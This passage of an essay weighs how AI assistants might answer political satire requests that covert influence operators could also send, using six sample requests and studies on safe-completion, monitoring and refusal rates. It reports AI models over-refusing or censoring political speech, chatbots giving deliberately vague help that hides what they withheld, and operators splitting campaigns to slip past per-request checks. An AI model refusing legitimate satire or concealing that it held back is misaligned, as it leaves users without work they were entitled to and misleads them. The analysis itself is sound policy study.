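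Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also compared the two versions on prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, against 87 per cent of the other's. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the other more helpful in 30 per cent. Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On prompts about biological risk, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers could do moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, but its graders and the reviewers agreed, which makes the result fairly convincing for the subjects it covered.

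Those subjects were illicit behaviour, erotic material, hate speech and private information, so the results don't show how the method would work for political writing. The method works for explosives because the harm depends on detail, and a model can leave out the figures and still teach the reader something. A cartoon has no safe general version, because removing the punchline would ruin the campaigner's strip without protecting anyone in Ohio from the contractor's.

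The grader also sees only the prompt and the answer, so both senders' strips should get full marks for safety, and the model should draw them as well as it can. This result is sensible, but it depends on how the company defines an unsafe answer. If graders took points off for hostility to a president, training would make every user's jokes about presidents milder, and a test for refusals would not detect the change.

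When Quelle and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write posts promoting claims from state-linked sources, it almost always did, but in 35.4 per cent of its replies it removed most or all of what made the claim harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a post in only 19.1 per cent of its replies. The study doesn't show whether safe-completion training caused the difference. Softening a post is useful when it promotes a claim about an invented plot to spread disease, but a model that does this might also tone down the exaggeration that satire depends on.

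Later research doesn't fill this gap. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps refusals in place and improves the explanations and alternatives that come with them. That does little to help a satirist who was wrongly refused and still needs the cartoon.

The method is more promising when a request contains a deceptive feature that the model can leave out.

### Six requests

Six requests show where these methods agree and where they need help:

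- The strip: "Draw a four-panel comic strip showing how data centres push up household electricity bills."
- The forty residents: "Now write forty versions as short posts, each in the voice of a different Ohio resident."
- The speech: "Write a parody speech in which the president admits he imposed tariffs because foreign leaders had stopped phoning him."
- The leak: "Set the speech out as a leaked transcript, with a time stamp and an official marking."
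- The Trump or Xi cartoon: a user writing in Chinese asks for a drawing of Trump as a toddler guarding his toys, or for the same drawing of Xi Jinping.
- The ministry's post: "We run the energy ministry's official account. Write a joke about our neighbour's power cuts for us to post there."

A company can combine most of the possible responses. The table compares what each one does by itself.

| Response | What an honest user loses | What a covert operator has to do | Where it helps most |
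|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The whole work | Use another model or hire someone | None of the six |
| Comply | Nothing | Nothing | The strip, the speech, the cartoon and the ministry's post |
| Ask the purpose | Time and some privacy | Type a lie | The forty residents, if the answer changes the format |
| Decline only deceptive features | A realistic frame or ready-made voices | Add them separately | The forty residents and the leak |
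| Limit scale | Convenience, for a few writers | Spread the requests out | The forty residents, slightly |
| Leave it to account-level enforcement | Some privacy | Avoid leaving a trail | Any of them, but only afterwards |

### The strip and the forty residents

The assistant should draw the strip. The strip has no deceptive feature to leave out, and a limit on scale wouldn't affect one drawing. The Model Spec's ban on asking about intent also makes sense here. If the user wanted a panel claiming that bills had tripled, the assistant could point out the error whether the user was a satirist or a covert state propagandist.

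The request for comments from forty residents is harder to answer. Some people would send it for honest reasons, such as a novelist, a teacher preparing a mock council meeting, or a programmer who needs sample comments to test a detector of fake ones. But the residents don't exist, and the comments would be ready to post.

The assistant can help most of these people without writing fake residents' posts. It could list arguments that residents might make, write role cards for the classroom, or draft one letter with gaps where real neighbours can add their own bills and street names. The letter would probably help the campaigner more than anonymous posts would, because a council pays more attention to real residents. The programmer would lose out, since a detector needs realistic fakes, but few people would be affected in this way.

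Asking the user a question can be useful if the answer affects the format rather than whether the assistant helps. A contractor who pretends to be a teacher and asks for role cards gets the same cards a real teacher would, and then has to turn them into posts.

Limiting the number of voices works less well, because a short story may need six and a propaganda operator can stay under the limit by requesting four at a time. The number is more useful as a reason for someone to review the account later, together with signs that the user wants the posts to seem unrelated.

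### The speech and the leak

The speech is ordinary parody, and the assistant should write it. Claude wouldn't be lying, because Askell and colleagues apply its honesty rules only to sincere statements, and both the user and Claude know that a parody isn't one. They leave possible harm to separate rules, but this speech only makes a president look lonely and petty.

The leaked transcript can use the same words, but the joke about phone calls is believable enough that many readers would mistake an official-looking transcript for a real one. The assistant can therefore provide the speech as a parody and decline to add the time stamp and the marking. It shouldn't refuse every imitation document, because satirists have long made them. A transcript in which the president puts a tariff on moonlight could carry any stamp, because the premise is too absurd to mislead readers. The marking becomes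 a problem when it makes a plausible invention look like evidence, or when the user says that readers should believe it.

Declining to add a time stamp prevents very little harm and barely inconveniences honest users, because anybody can add one in a word processor. The remaining reason to decline is that the company would otherwise take part in the deception. A printer has the same good reason not to forge an official stamp, even if the customer could forge it with a pen. Declining would prevent more harm if the request were for a realistic recording of the president's voice, which is harder to make by hand.

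How the assistant declines also matters. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate 3,840 exchanges with chatbots, after giving each person an innocent or malicious motive to imagine. The motive hardly affected how people felt about a reply. Partial help, which in this study meant a deliberately vague reply that looked cooperative and never admitted to holding anything back, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusal. The result may not apply to an assistant that openly declines part of a task.

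An assistant that did this with the leak would be deceiving its user to prevent deception. Askell and colleagues want Claude to say when it isn't doing all or part of a task, though it needn't say why. For the leak, a sentence such as "I've written this as a parody and left out the official marking" would be enough. Users may like this less than the vague version, but they will know what they have been given.

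### Trump, Xi and the ministry

The assistant should draw both cartoons equally well. A company can check this with a test, based on the method of Liu and colleagues, that changes only the leader's name or the language.

Covert operators may be more common among people who ask for Trump cartoons in Chinese. If they were twenty times as common there as among satirists in general, one request in 500 would be covert, using the earlier base rate. Refusing them all would still turn away 499 honest people for each operator. Many would be people like Wen, who have fewer safe places to publish than most satirists.

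An assistant that was stricter about satire of Xi would help suppress the speech that Chinese censors target. Some models already come close to this. Quelle and colleagues compared how readily models wrote posts about harmless political facts and about well-documented facts critical of China. Compliance was lower for the critical facts by 55 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 64 for Kimi K3 and 78 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Kimi's developer blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China before the model could answer. Asking the user to explain the cartoon's purpose would also do harm, because a dissident would have to put a political motive in writing.

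The ministry's post is state propaganda, and it is foreign to the neighbours who will read it. But the ministry has said who it is and will post the joke under its own name. If the joke contains no lie or threat, the assistant should write it, whether the ministry is in Washington, Tehran or Canberra. Refusing would also encourage officials to hide the sponsor, because an official who was refused after naming the ministry could remove its name and try again.

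Even when the ministry acts openly, the assistant should refuse to help it tell voters the wrong polling day or abuse a named dissident, just as it would refuse anyone else. A company may also decline to serve some governments, as Anthropic does through its rules on ownership and location, but that is a decision about customers and has little to do with the joke. The user may also not work for the ministry. An impostor is unlikely to do much damage with a joke but could with an emergency announcement that carries the ministry's seal, so the assistant has good reason to leave out the seal.

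### Splitting the job

An operator can divide a campaign into tasks that all look innocent. Someone who can't get forty residents in one reply can ask for one resident in each of forty conversations. The "Data Center Bandwagon" users did much of their work in small pieces. According to OpenAI, they had ChatGPT extract usernames, remove links, format data for worksheets and write code to automate logging in to social media. Most of that is ordinary office work. Linder and colleagues admit that their scales can miss an attack when used to rate each request separately.

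This objection is strongest when the pieces combine into something dangerous, such as instructions for a weapon. The pieces of a satire campaign combine into comic strips and a spreadsheet, and the operator still has to deceive people on a platform. Splitting the work also takes time and leaves more records. Under the constitution, Claude should think about policies partly so that it notices when a harmless-looking piece belongs to a task it would decline as a whole, though it can do this only for the pieces it sees.

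Investigators can connect the parts of a campaign if all of them come from one account, and often if they come from several accounts at one company. They can't if the operator draws the strip with ChatGPT, writes the residents with an open-weight model and manages the spreadsheet by hand. Then only the social media platform has a chance of seeing the whole campaign, however an AI assistant answers any single request.

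### Reading people's accounts

The more an assistant leaves to investigators, the more private conversations they may read. A dissident's drafts can reveal sources, friends and plans. Even if the company never misuses them, a hacker might steal them, a dishonest employee might pass them on, or a court might order the company to hand them over. Wen could reasonably prefer occasional refusals to having the company's staff read everything she writes.

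AI Snake Oil argued that reviewing an account is much easier than judging one query, and that the risk of suspension may deter some people. Both points are probably right, but they show that monitoring is effective without showing that it is harmless. The newsletter also acknowledged that there was little reliable evidence on how well monitoring worked, because developers published little about it.

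A company can reduce the danger by being careful about what triggers a review. Asking for invented residents or for code to run many accounts is a much better reason for one than writing in Chinese or mocking a president. Reviewers can start with automated summaries and read the conversations only when the pattern is hard to explain innocently. The company can also delete records it no longer needs, tell people why it closed their accounts, and have a different person consider their appeals. It should publish how many decisions it later reversed, which would give outsiders at least a rough idea of how often it is wrong about people like Wen.

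These limits would let some operators escape and would also leave a dissident dependent on the company's good behaviour. Someone who can't accept that can run an open-weight model at home, where no company sees the drafts, although this takes technical skill and a decent computer.

### Companies as judges of politics

AI companies have no special expertise in deciding whose politics are legitimate. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models helped users get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules in only 40.4 per cent of cases where helping required no dangerous knowledge. The models distinguished these rules from ordinary ones to some extent, helping with only 7.1 per cent of comparable requests about ordinary rules. But Gemini 3.1 Pro helped in 64.3 per cent of the cases with bad rules and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 42.9 per cent, so a dissident's chances of getting help depend heavily on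 which company's model they use.

Companies also have their own interests, and the electricity strip attacks the industry that OpenAI and Anthropic belong to. Askell and colleagues tell Claude not to favour Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help people, except to avoid legal, reputational or similar harm that Claude itself would cause. That exception could be stretched to cover an embarrassing cartoon. An outsider could test for favouritism by asking each assistant for the same joke about its own company, a rival and an oil producer.

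Declining only deceptive features takes less political judgement than deciding who deserves help. Recognising that forty residents don't exist, or that a transcript never leaked, doesn't require deciding whether the data centre is a good idea or whether Iran or the United States started a war. Someone still has to judge whether readers would believe the transcript, and a company may be quicker to call a fake dangerous when it embarrasses the company's friends.

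If an assistant instead judged a message by who else is promoting it, a foreign state broadcaster could make the Ohio campaigner's complaint unacceptable just by repeating it. Quelle and colleagues left claims that their fact-checker rated true out of the main scores, but they regard even an accurate claim as potentially harmful when a state campaign is spreading it. This is a reasonable way to study such campaigns, but using it as a rule for answering requests would give governments that power over what an assistant accepts.
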